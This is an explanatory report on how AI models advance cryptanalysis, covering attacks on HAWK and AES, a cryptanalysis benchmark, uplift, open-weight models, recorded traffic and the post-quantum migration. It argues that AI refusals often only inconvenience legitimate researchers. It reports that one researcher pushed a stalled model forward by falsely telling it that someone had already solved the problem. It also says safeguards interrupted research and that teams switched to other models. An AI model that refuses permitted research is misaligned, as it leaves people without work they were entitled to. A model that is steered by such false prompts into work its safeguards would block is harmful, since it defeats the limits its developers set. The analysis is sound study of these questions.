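At first the model produced little except explanations of why the task was hopeless. The researcher replied with a few short messages insisting on new and publishable work. After three days the model had the main idea, and after a few more it had a complete attack. By then it had generated about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which also cost roughly $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) points out that the researchers, not the model, chose to study AES. They also turned down easier targets and kept the search on seven rounds.

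The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack it builds on, but it is still impractical. It takes about 2^89 cipher operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt around 2^105 blocks of data that the attacker chooses, all with the same key. A machine that encrypted a billion blocks a second would need about 90,000 times the age of the universe to do this. Jon Callas, a veteran security engineer, wrote that this was "not going to happen in our space-time continuum" (Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*). Everyone who uses AES uses all its rounds, and this attack would pose no practical threat even to someone who left out three of them.

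*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes an attack that was hard to check because nobody can run it in full. Anthropic's staff measured parts of it separately and ran a complete version against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. Nasr and Carlini, who wrote the paper, needed nearly a month and several hundred hours of work to become confident that the method was correct. Neither specializes in cryptography, so experts might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was far easier to check because anyone with a suitable server could run it on the small version of HAWK and see whether the recovered key produced valid signatures.

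On the blog Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University called the HAWK result "very meaningful" and the AES result a small increment in knowledge. He also argued that checking results has become the bottleneck, since models are even better at producing convincing mistakes than real discoveries. This slows academic research but gives the public only limited protection, because an attacker can easily check an attack on a real system by trying it.

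Anthropic also reported early results on other weakened ciphers. The most striking was an attack on a version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, with only 13 of its 24 rounds. The best published attack on that version needed about 2^86 steps. The new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, but it does not affect the full cipher.

### A standard test of code-breaking

The two experiments tested one model on problems that its developer had chosen. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 191 tasks that researchers at ETH Zurich, several other universities and Anthropic built for a broader comparison. Most of the cryptographic designs in the collection come from four NIST contests.

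In each task, a model gets the source code of a cryptographic design and has two hours to write a program that breaks it, for example by recovering a key or forging a signature. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries a real attacker could make. The researchers then run the model's program again with new secrets, so a persuasive but wrong argument scores nothing. Each model gets two attempts at a task and solves it if either attempt succeeds.

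The first tier has 49 designs with previously published practical attacks. The second has 142 designs with no known attack fast enough to use in the test, and the researchers created up to three weakened versions of each.

| Model | First-tier designs broken, out of 49 | Second-tier designs broken in at least one version, out of 142 | Success rate on second-tier designs at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
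| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

These scores make the models look better at cryptanalysis than they are. About a fifth of the first-tier successes exploited programming mistakes in the designers' sample code rather than flaws in the designs themselves. The attacks in that tier are also public, so a model may have remembered one from training. To test for this, the researchers used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Several models broke it when they could collect much more data than the published attack needs, but none rediscovered the published method.

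Programming mistakes account for even more of the full-strength successes in the second tier. The models broke 14 of those designs, ten through errors in the sample code, two through gaps in the written specification, and two, SpoC and KINDI, through flaws in the design itself. SpoC and KINDI had both lost in NIST contests, but their flaws seem to have been unknown, and two models found the one in SpoC independently. KINDI's designers had published a security proof that turned out to contain an error.

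When the models failed, they had often identified the right weakness but run out of time before turning it into a working program. Fluri and colleagues therefore gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. Its first-tier score rose from 42 to 47, and it broke SIKE, the post-quantum candidate that no model had broken in the shorter test. In most of the tasks that Mythos 5 solved only with the extra time, it had found the weakness within the first two hours. An attacker with more time could presumably get better results from these models than the table shows.

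The models have also improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine first-tier designs and Opus 4.6 broke 30. Two later benchmarks, both from September, cover related skills but don't measure whether a model can find a new attack. *CESBench* (2026) is about protecting cryptography inside physical devices, and *ACTS* (2026) is about recognising which cipher someone has used.

### How much of this is uplift

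None of this evidence directly measures how much AI adds, because CryptanalysisBench compares models only with one another, and Anthropic had no second team working on HAWK or AES without AI. Some evidence does indicate how close other people already were to the same results.

Human researchers were already very close to the attack on HAWK. *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) had shown that the scheme would lose half its bits of security if an attacker could meet a certain condition, and the model found a way to meet it. Van Gent now thinks that only "one modest step" was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in the same article that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded and that choosing the right direction is harder than taking the last step. The university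 adds that a human reached similar results later that week.

The timing of two papers that reached a public archive just after Anthropic's announcement suggests that specialists would have weakened HAWK and improved the AES attack fairly soon anyway. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), received on 30 July, shrinks the hardest problem in an attack on HAWK by about a quarter, whereas Anthropic's paper shrinks it by half. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), received a day earlier, improves on the same 2013 attack that Anthropic's model had started from. It is unclear whether either team used AI. For specialists, the model may have brought the HAWK attack forward by a month or two, since Anthropic had its version by June.

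AI probably helped the person who ran the HAWK experiment enormously. Without it, someone with no expertise in lattices would have had almost no chance of producing that attack in 60 hours, or perhaps at all. This is the most worrying result in the public evidence because it suggests that money and a good model can partly replace years of training. But the researcher had a relevant education, colleagues to consult, and a model that the public could not use. A criminal with a chatbot subscription has a much smaller advantage, and one experiment can't show how much smaller.

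Specialists have also reported large benefits from commercially available models. In June 2026, four researchers proposed a much more powerful attack on HAWK that relied on several unproven assumptions. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, spent two days testing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts, and found that one assumption did not hold. After Anthropic's announcement, Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, concluded that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Saarinen, 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*).

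Saarinen's experiments with AI also led to an improved attack on weak versions of McEliece, an old family of encryption methods. The attack solved several public challenges that were unsolved when a prize contest ended in 2024, one of them in about six minutes on a laptop. It extends other researchers' published method and works only for settings that the standard version, Classic McEliece, does not use.

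Saarinen estimates that some recent programming work in cryptography would have taken five times as long without AI. That may well be right, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become any better at judging how long their work would have taken without AI.

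A proper uplift study would randomly divide people of similar skill into groups, one using the model and another using only the internet, textbooks and ordinary mathematical software. Both groups would attack the same designs, preferably ones with unpublished flaws known to the organisers, so that nobody could look up the answer and a success would harm no one. The main result would be the difference in the percentage of each group that produced a working attack. The organisers would need to report results separately for novices, trained mathematicians and specialists, because the HAWK experiment suggests that the uplift differs greatly between them. A third group, using the model with its safeguards switched on, would show how much of the uplift a refusal policy removes.

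Such a study would be easier to run with students than with experts. Suppose that 10 per cent of people succeed without AI and 30 per cent with it (invented figures). The organisers would need about 60 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. They could recruit 120 computer science students at one large university, but would struggle to find that many specialists in lattice attacks worldwide.

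No one seems to have published a controlled trial of this kind for cryptanalysis, so companies and regulators have to infer the uplift from success stories, which are a biased sample. Anthropic described the attacks that worked, but did not say how many other designs its researchers tried without success or what those attempts cost. Readers of the published accounts therefore can't estimate the chance that another $100,000 would produce another attack.

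### How far behind the open models are

A model's refusal achieves little if the attacker can get the same help from another model, especially an open-weight one, whose developer can't enforce a refusal. On known attacks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only slightly behind the ordinary commercial models. It broke 32 first-tier designs, compared with 30 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Opus 4.7.

GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos 5, the best model in the test, by a much wider margin. Mythos 5 broke two and a half times as many second-tier designs as GLM-5.2. On the least weakened versions, where new ideas matter most, Mythos 5 found genuine attacks on about eight designs, while each of the other four models found them on about one. Three of those four were leading commercial models of the time, so the gap was more between Mythos 5 and the other models than between closed and open models.

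A Chinese team that includes Xiaoyun Wang, whose earlier team broke MD5, has since used publicly available AI models to attack weakened hash functions. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen results on weakened versions of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash function, and on hash functions built from AES-128 with fewer rounds. One result solved a challenge that Keccak's designers had left open since 2011, but it covered six rounds of a smaller version, while SHA-3 has 24 rounds. Two of the thirteen fell outside the official limits of the Keccak contest. The full versions of SHA-3 and AES are unaffected.

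The team spent less than $1,000 on running the models for all thirteen results, about a hundredth of the cost of either Anthropic experiment. That figure excludes the value of the team's expertise and the computing power for the attacks themselves, some of which needed a cluster of servers. The researchers say they did little beyond choosing targets, providing computers and occasionally suggesting a new approach, but their expertise still had value. When a model stopped working on the Keccak challenge, a novice might have accepted that. One of the researchers instead told it, falsely, that someone had already solved the problem, and the model then dropped an unnecessary assumption and found a way forward.

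It is hard to tell how much of this the open-weight models could have done by themselves, because the team used DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi alongside versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are closed, and did not break down the results by model. The team found that safeguards on the closed models often interrupted the work, which made the open ones more reliable in practice. Safeguards also prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and they could use Mythos 5 only because some of them worked with Anthropic.

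Both teams were doing legitimate research on designs that protect nobody's data, and both carried on with other models. An attacker could also switch models, so the value of one company's refusal depends on how much better its model is than the best alternative the attacker can use. To take invented figures, suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success with the company's model and a 4 per cent chance with an open one. Refusing lowers the attacker's chance by one percentage point. If the open model offers only a 0.1 per cent chance, refusing removes almost all of the risk.

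For known attacks and heavily weakened designs, the evidence suggests that the alternatives are nearly as good, so a refusal mostly inconveniences students and researchers. For new attacks on deployed cryptography, the alternatives may be far worse. The only AI models publicly known to have found such attacks are unreleased ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, and no open-weight model has publicly come close. While that remains true, a refusal by those two companies could matter a great deal, but its value will fall as open models improve, which the companies can't prevent by refusing more requests.

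## How recorded traffic and the migration change the risk

If refusing requests only delays a quantum attack, the value of refusing depends on what happens during the delay. Engineers may use the time to replace vulnerable encryption, but an adversary may already have copies of messages sent with the old encryption. Some of the damage may therefore be happening now, years before anyone has a machine that can run the attack, because much of what people send today will still be sensitive when someone can read it.

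### How an adversary reads old messages

An eavesdropper with access to a cable or a router can copy the encrypted traffic that passes through and store it. Security agencies call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later." The copy includes the opening messages in which the two machines agreed on a secret key. The eavesdropper can't use those messages today, but a practical attack on the public-key method would reveal the key and so the whole session. A new attack on key agreement that ran on ordinary computers would also decrypt the recordings, possibly much sooner than a quantum attack.

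MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe's post-quantum encryption race* (2026) points out that new encryption protects future exchanges but leaves captured traffic exposed. A company that upgrades later can re-encrypt its own files, but not copies that someone else holds.

An adversary with a quantum computer would still have to choose what to read. Many older web connections relied on a server's long-term RSA key, so breaking that one key would open every recorded session that used it. Each modern connection uses a fresh key, which the attacker would have to break separately. At 20 minutes a key, roughly what Google's researchers estimated for elliptic curves, one machine could open about 26,000 sessions a year, fewer than a busy website handles in an hour. Its owner would presumably target diplomats and weapons engineers rather than ordinary shoppers.

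### What officials say and what the evidence shows

American officials have become more definite in saying that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. In August 2023 the NSA, CISA and NIST warned that attackers "could target" the nation's most sensitive information and decrypt it later. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), described the collection as a "risk". The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, which has the same title, went slightly further, saying that foreign actors "may already be collecting" encrypted information. By 2 December the NSA had dropped the qualification, writing that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

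The NSA names no adversary, target or incident in that sentence. It is in a good position to know, because it watches foreign intelligence services and does similar work itself. But outsiders can't check the claim, and the agency made it in an advisory meant to get people to hurry.

Direct evidence of recording is hard to find, because victims don't notice when their traffic is copied. The best-documented cases involve the United States. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 included surveillance rules that let the NSA keep encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking. Decades earlier, in 1943, US Army codebreakers began studying a collection of encrypted Soviet telegrams. From 1946 they could read parts of some of them, because Soviet clerks had used some key pages twice. The telegrams helped to expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow.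 The project, later called Venona, continued until 1980, when some of the messages were almost forty years old.

Other documents from Snowden suggest that collection on this scale has limits. Britain's GCHQ ran a system that tapped undersea cables but kept the content for only about three days because there was too much to store. Storage is cheaper now, but traffic has grown too. Capable states presumably keep encrypted traffic from their most valuable targets, such as foreign ministries. It is much less clear how much they keep from others, such as shopkeepers, who have less reason to worry.

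### Why old signatures are safer than old messages

A recorded message can lose its secrecy years after it was sent, but most signatures only need to resist forgery until they are checked. When a browser connects to a bank in 2026, it checks the bank's signature within a fraction of a second. Someone who learns to forge that signature in 2034 can't use it to impersonate the bank in the 2026 connection.

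Forged signatures would still be dangerous from the day an attack became possible. The G7's cybersecurity working group warned in September that attackers with a powerful quantum computer could impersonate trusted organisations and forge data (Woollacott, 2026, *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*). Defenders therefore have to replace signatures before an attack is possible, and replace key agreement years earlier where it protects long-lived secrets.

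Some signatures have to last. If two companies sign a thirty-year lease with RSA in 2026, a forger in 2040 could produce a different lease with an equally valid signature and an old date on it. The companies can prevent this by having a trusted archive record a hash, or fingerprint, of the real lease before anyone can forge signatures, because hash functions would survive a quantum attack. Equipment is harder to protect, because a satellite or a car may accept any software update with a valid signature, and its maker may be unable to change how it checks signatures after it leaves the factory. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has the same concern about equipment that agencies buy today, some of which may be impossible to secure later.

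### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test for whether an organisation is moving too slowly. It uses three lengths of time, all in years:

- x is how long the information has to stay secret.
- y is how long the organisation will take to finish its migration.
- z is how long it will be until someone has a practical attack on the old encryption.

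The organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

The last message under the old encryption is sent y years from now and has to stay secret for another x years. If the attack arrives z years from now and z is less than x + y, an adversary who recorded the message can read it while it still has to be secret. In that case, x + y − z years' worth of traffic is exposed.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an organisation has data that must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take another 4 years, and an attack will be possible in 8 years. These numbers are illustrative, and the 8 years in particular is not a forecast. Six years of traffic are exposed (10 + 4 − 8 = 6). When the attack becomes possible at the end of 2034, messages from 2024 or earlier will no longer need to be secret, and messages from 2031 onwards will use the new encryption. Messages from 2025 to 2030 are at risk if somebody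 recorded them.

| Illustrative case | x | y | z | Years exposed | Traffic at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Attack two years earlier | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2023 to 2030 |
| Attack one year earlier, migration one year sooner | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2024 to 2029 |
| Migration takes until 2035 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 2025 to 2035 |

If the attack comes a year sooner, finishing the migration a year sooner brings the total back to six years of exposed messages, but they are not the same six years. The earlier attack exposes messages from 2024, which people can't take back, while the faster migration protects messages from 2030, which nobody has written yet. If an organisation sent its most sensitive messages in 2024, migrating faster won't protect them.

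The total in the last row understates the harm of the slow migration. The attack arrives a year before the migration is finished, so throughout 2035 an adversary could read messages in real time.

How long a secret matters makes the most difference. A code that a bank texts to a customer expires within minutes, so x is practically zero, and with the same y and z nothing is exposed. For an informant's identity or a person's genetic data, x might be 50 years. The exposed period would then run from 1985 to 2030, which covers practically everything the organisation has ever sent with these methods.

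Of the three numbers, z is the hardest to estimate. OMB wrote in its June memorandum that a quantum computer able to break today's public-key encryption might arrive "in the coming decade". People also tend to underestimate y. Cryptographers published the first serious attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, but the main browsers still accepted certificates that relied on it until 2017. The inequality doesn't account for whether anyone recorded the traffic or would bother to decrypt it, so it gives an upper limit on the damage.

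### How far the migration has got

NIST's 2024 standards include a fallback signature scheme, SLH-DSA, in case lattice-based schemes are broken. It relies only on hash functions, but it is slower than ML-DSA and its signatures are much larger. Key agreement has no standardized fallback yet. NIST chose HQC for that role in 2025, but in June OMB still listed it among possible future standards.

The deadlines mostly follow the logic of recorded traffic, with key agreement before signatures and long-lived secrets before everything else.

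| Organisation | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must resist quantum attacks | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 31 December 2031 |
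| US civilian agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| European Union | High-risk uses | End of 2030 |

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives the dates for Google and for national security purchases. Otto also describes the June order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which is a little too broad. The order's 2030 and 2031 dates apply to systems the government classes as high-value or high-impact, and the rest can wait until 2035 under OMB's memorandum M-26-15. Agencies had until 22 October to submit their plans, and they should give priority to systems whose data will still be "mission-sensitive in 2030", a criterion that corresponds to Mosca's x.

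Britain kept its dates after the December warning but, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, changed the tone of its advice and the reason it gave. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, asked organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. EU governments agreed on a joint roadmap in 2025. It asks each country to start by the end of 2026, finish high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and finish as much of the rest as is feasible by 2035. The NIS Cooperation Group, through which EU governments work together on cybersecurity, ran a survey that August and September to get feedback on the roadmap, according to the European Commission's *EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would use public IT purchasing to promote the migration, according to Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission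 legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026).

Web browsing is well ahead of these timetables. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that slightly more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key agreement. That figure is over a year old and covers only one company's network. It also excludes Cloudflare's connections to websites' own servers, which may use older key agreement. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, found that most browsers and web servers now support ML-KEM, as do the messaging apps Signal and iMessage.

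Web browsing moved to the new method quickly because a few companies could switch it on in an ordinary software update. Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, has seen much less use of the new signatures, and most organisations also have old equipment that no one can update remotely. In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating federal civilian systems would cost about $7 billion over ten years.

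Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating about three and a half years before the federal deadline for key agreement. Their date shows what is possible for young companies with modern software and plenty of engineers, but it isn't a reasonable expectation for a hospital with twenty-year-old scanners.

### What the lattice papers mean for the new standards

Traffic that uses ML-KEM can be recorded too, so if someone breaks ML-KEM in 2045, today's upgrades will have protected secrets for only about twenty years. That is why cryptographers took Anthropic's papers of 30 November seriously, even though the attack in them is useless in practice.

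Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day as the papers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, which have a regular algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use such lattices. Cryptographers had believed that the work needed to solve these problems grew exponentially with their size. With Anthropic's algorithm, it grows far more slowly, at a quasi-polynomial rate.

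A method whose number of steps grows more slowly with problem size helps an attacker only when the problem is large enough. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/2) steps for a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, not estimates of the real attack. At n = 256, the old method takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^640, so the new method is no help. At n = 4,096, the old method takes 2^2048 steps and the new one takes 2^1440, so the new method is faster, but both are still impossible to run.

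The new standards use sizes small enough that the older attacks work better than the new one. CIRG estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is no closer to being useful against the stronger versions, because they add more components of the same size, and the new algorithm gains its advantage only when each component gets larger.

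Anthropic found no better attack on the standards that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern and are less efficient. Some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence in their favour. But the panel also mentioned a separate recent line of attack on structured lattices, which runs on ordinary computers and builds on a theoretical result from OpenAI. That attack is only slightly faster than exponential, but two theoretical results have now weakened the case for structured lattices in a short time, and CIRG expects people to improve Anthropic's attack soon.

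In response, NIST stood by its standards but called it "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to revisit their projections in light of what AI can do. The NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Ryan advised people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is.

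CIRG mainly advised continuing the migration, because delay would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. It also recommended the strongest version of each standard that an application can handle, systems that can switch methods quickly, and hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both.

Cryptographers were arguing about hybrids before the papers appeared. In June, *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, criticised an argument for using ML-KEM alone rather than in a hybrid with an elliptic curve. The argument was that, at the sizes in use, no known attack exploited the structure of these lattices to do better than attacks on lattices in general. That was still true five months later, but Anthropic had shown that the structure can be exploited at larger sizes, which makes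 the argument less reassuring.

However, the most common hybrid, which pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, would not help against this attack. Any quantum computer large enough to run an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm could easily break the elliptic curve. The pairing is useful if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit. To guard recorded traffic against a quantum attack on lattices, an organisation would need to combine ML-KEM with a post-quantum method that isn't based on lattices, such as HQC. OMB regards hybrids as an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", and a second post-quantum method would add to the cost. That is probably not worth it yet for most traffic, but it may be for secrets that must last fifty years.

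Recorded traffic is another reason to look for flaws in new methods during the migration. Organisations have used ML-KEM to protect their traffic for only a few years. If ML-KEM has a serious weakness, each year before someone finds it adds another year of recordings that an adversary could eventually read.

### What refusing can do for traffic already recorded

A model that refuses to help can only delay an attack on traffic that has already been recorded, because refusing doesn't delete the recording or strengthen its encryption. The delay protects only the secrets that expire before the attack succeeds.

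In the starting example, delaying the attack from 2034 to 2035 protects the messages sent in 2025, because their ten years of secrecy will be over by then. It also shortens the time an adversary has to use the rest. A refusal therefore helps most with secrets that must last a moderate time. Secrets that expire within days were never at risk from recording, and one more year makes little difference to a secret that must last fifty years.

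Refusing to help also reduces the risk only if it delays an attack. One company's refusal may barely delay a quantum attack, because the timing depends mostly on hardware. But if only the best models can find a method of attack that runs on ordinary computers, the refusal could delay that attack by years.

Refusing to help can increase the risk if it slows the migration. In Mosca's terms, if a policy delays the attack by *a* months and the migration by *b* months, exposed traffic changes by *b* − *a* months' worth. For example, a hypothetical policy that delayed the attack by three months and the migration by six would expose three more months of traffic. Refusing to develop a new attack on RSA should barely slow the migration, but refusing to help an administrator find every server that still uses RSA could slow it noticeably. OMB told agencies that manual searches are often insufficient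 and recommended automated tools. AI models do this kind of tedious searching well.

The owners of recorded secrets can sometimes change the risk more than any AI model or migration can. A company that sent passwords over a vulnerable connection can easily change them, which makes the recorded ones useless. A government can move an informant to safety before a foreign service learns the name. No similar step protects a medical history, which stays true for as long as the patient lives.

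## Whether keeping a weakness secret protects anyone

An AI company can refuse requests to keep people from finding an attack, but once its own researchers have found a weakness, it has to decide how much to tell the people who rely on the cryptographic method. Details help engineers decide what to replace first, but they also help a rival find the same flaw. Several cryptographic discoveries that governments and companies kept secret later became public, so we can see how long the discoverers stayed ahead and what they gained from it.

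### How long earlier secrets lasted

| Discovery | Who knew first | Who published it independently | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking symmetric ciphers | IBM, 1974 (the NSA knew already) | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
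| The method now called Diffie–Hellman | GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| The flaw in the NSA's 1993 hash function | The NSA, by 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | At least 3 years |

IBM's team discovered differential cryptanalysis while designing DES, and built the cipher to resist it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 why IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Secrecy worked well for people who used DES, who were protected from the first day without needing to know why. People who used other ciphers got neither the protection nor a warning. In 1987 cryptographers at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, published a cipher called FEAL that was badly vulnerable to differential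 cryptanalysis, which IBM had by then known about for thirteen years.

Once outsiders had the technique, they soon went beyond it. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack on DES that the cipher's designers don't seem to have prepared for. The next year Matsui used it to recover a key in 50 days with twelve workstations.

GCHQ's discoveries were inventions rather than weaknesses, so keeping them secret left nobody exposed. But they show how quickly others can find the same thing without a hint. James Ellis worked out that public-key cryptography was possible, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods within four years. When GCHQ disclosed this work in 1997, most of it had been public for more than twenty years because outside researchers had found it independently.

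The hash function is the closest precedent for December 2026, because the NSA told people what to switch to without saying what was wrong. Cryptographers still needed three years to find the flaw, even though they had a considerable clue in being able to compare the old version with the new one.

These leads may all be shorter than typical, because the list can include only secrets that came out. An intelligence agency may know of a weakness that no outsider has found in forty years.

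### A break that its discoverers published at once

NIST moved SIKE, a post-quantum candidate, into a further round of its contest on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack on SIKE, along with a program that anyone could run on a single processor core. Other cryptographers extended the attack within two weeks, and SIKE's designers soon announced that nobody should use the scheme.

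Engineers had almost nothing to replace when SIKE was broken. Google and Cloudflare had tested it on real web traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so breaking SIKE alone would not let anyone read recordings of that traffic.

Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE used a theorem from pure mathematics published in 1997. The method behind SIKE appeared in 2011, and for eleven years nobody publicly connected the two. An intelligence agency that privately made the connection could have kept quiet, waited for NIST to standardise SIKE and then read the messages it protected. Castryck and Decru prevented this by publishing their attack. Anthropic also published its attack on HAWK in full, after giving the designers several weeks' notice.

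Publishing a weakness immediately is reasonable when few people use the design and good alternatives exist. It would be reckless to do the same with a practical attack on elliptic curves, because billions of devices use them and replacing them will take years.

### Google's proof that kept the method hidden

In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won a mathematical contest in Venice by solving thirty cubic equations that a rival had set. Tartaglia's answers convinced people that he had a general method, although he had not shown it to them. A zero-knowledge proof similarly lets someone prove that a hidden object has a certain property while revealing nothing else about it.

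Google Quantum AI used one in March 2026 to support its estimate for breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve. Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* says the company had previously published its work on quantum attacks in full. This time it published the qubit and gate counts but withheld the circuits.

Craig Gidney, who found the main improvement around mid-2025, wanted to publish it, but others objected, and the proof was a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) puts the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer could exist within years at between 10 and 50 per cent. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption, and a published attack could help attackers more than defenders.

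Google also had a reason not to publish the numbers without evidence. Owners of a cryptocurrency can lose money just because other people lose confidence in it, so Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unfounded estimate can itself be an attack. They had consulted the US government about the release, and urged other research teams to do something similar.

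To make the proof, Google wrote a program that runs a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. The proof shows that Google ran this program on a hidden circuit, and that the circuit passed within the stated limits. A reader learns that such a circuit exists and almost certainly works, but not how to build it. The proof covers only one step, which the full attack repeats 28 times. It also doesn't cover the physical machine, so the estimate of under 500,000 physical qubits still depends on the usual hardware assumptions.

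The proof was also only as reliable as the program. In April the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the program to produce a proof of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted it. Google fixed the bugs, which had not affected its estimate. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it rather than in scientific experts. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published the program.

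Cryptographers disagreed about the approach from the start. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, considered it reasonable in principle for a problem with "no good precedent". Simon (2026), who was usually doubtful of attacks whose details were withheld, asked how much margin Google's 2029 migration date left in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a thread on a public forum about post-quantum cryptography. Jeffrey Burdges replied there that a capable state could always hire people to reproduce the result. Burdges saw the proof as a "cute way to generate buzz" and gain time to finish other papers. In the same thread, the consultant Marin Ivezic defended the proof as arguably a stronger check than peer review for this kind of claim.

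Burdges was right about how easily someone could reproduce the result, though the person who did so worked at a public research institute. On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of Inria, in France, published complete circuits that used about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) explained that publishing everything followed the practice of earlier papers, which aimed to make their results fully reproducible.

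Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and admitted that Google had not expected the secret to last the year. Google's researchers had already published the main idea in a paper on another problem. Gidney now thinks that researchers "should just publish openly". Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and knowing that it has a solution gives them a great advantage. A violent attacker can also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Ivezic had come round to the same view by June. Ivezic (2026) argued in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams could now use the figures with confidence because the designs behind them were open.

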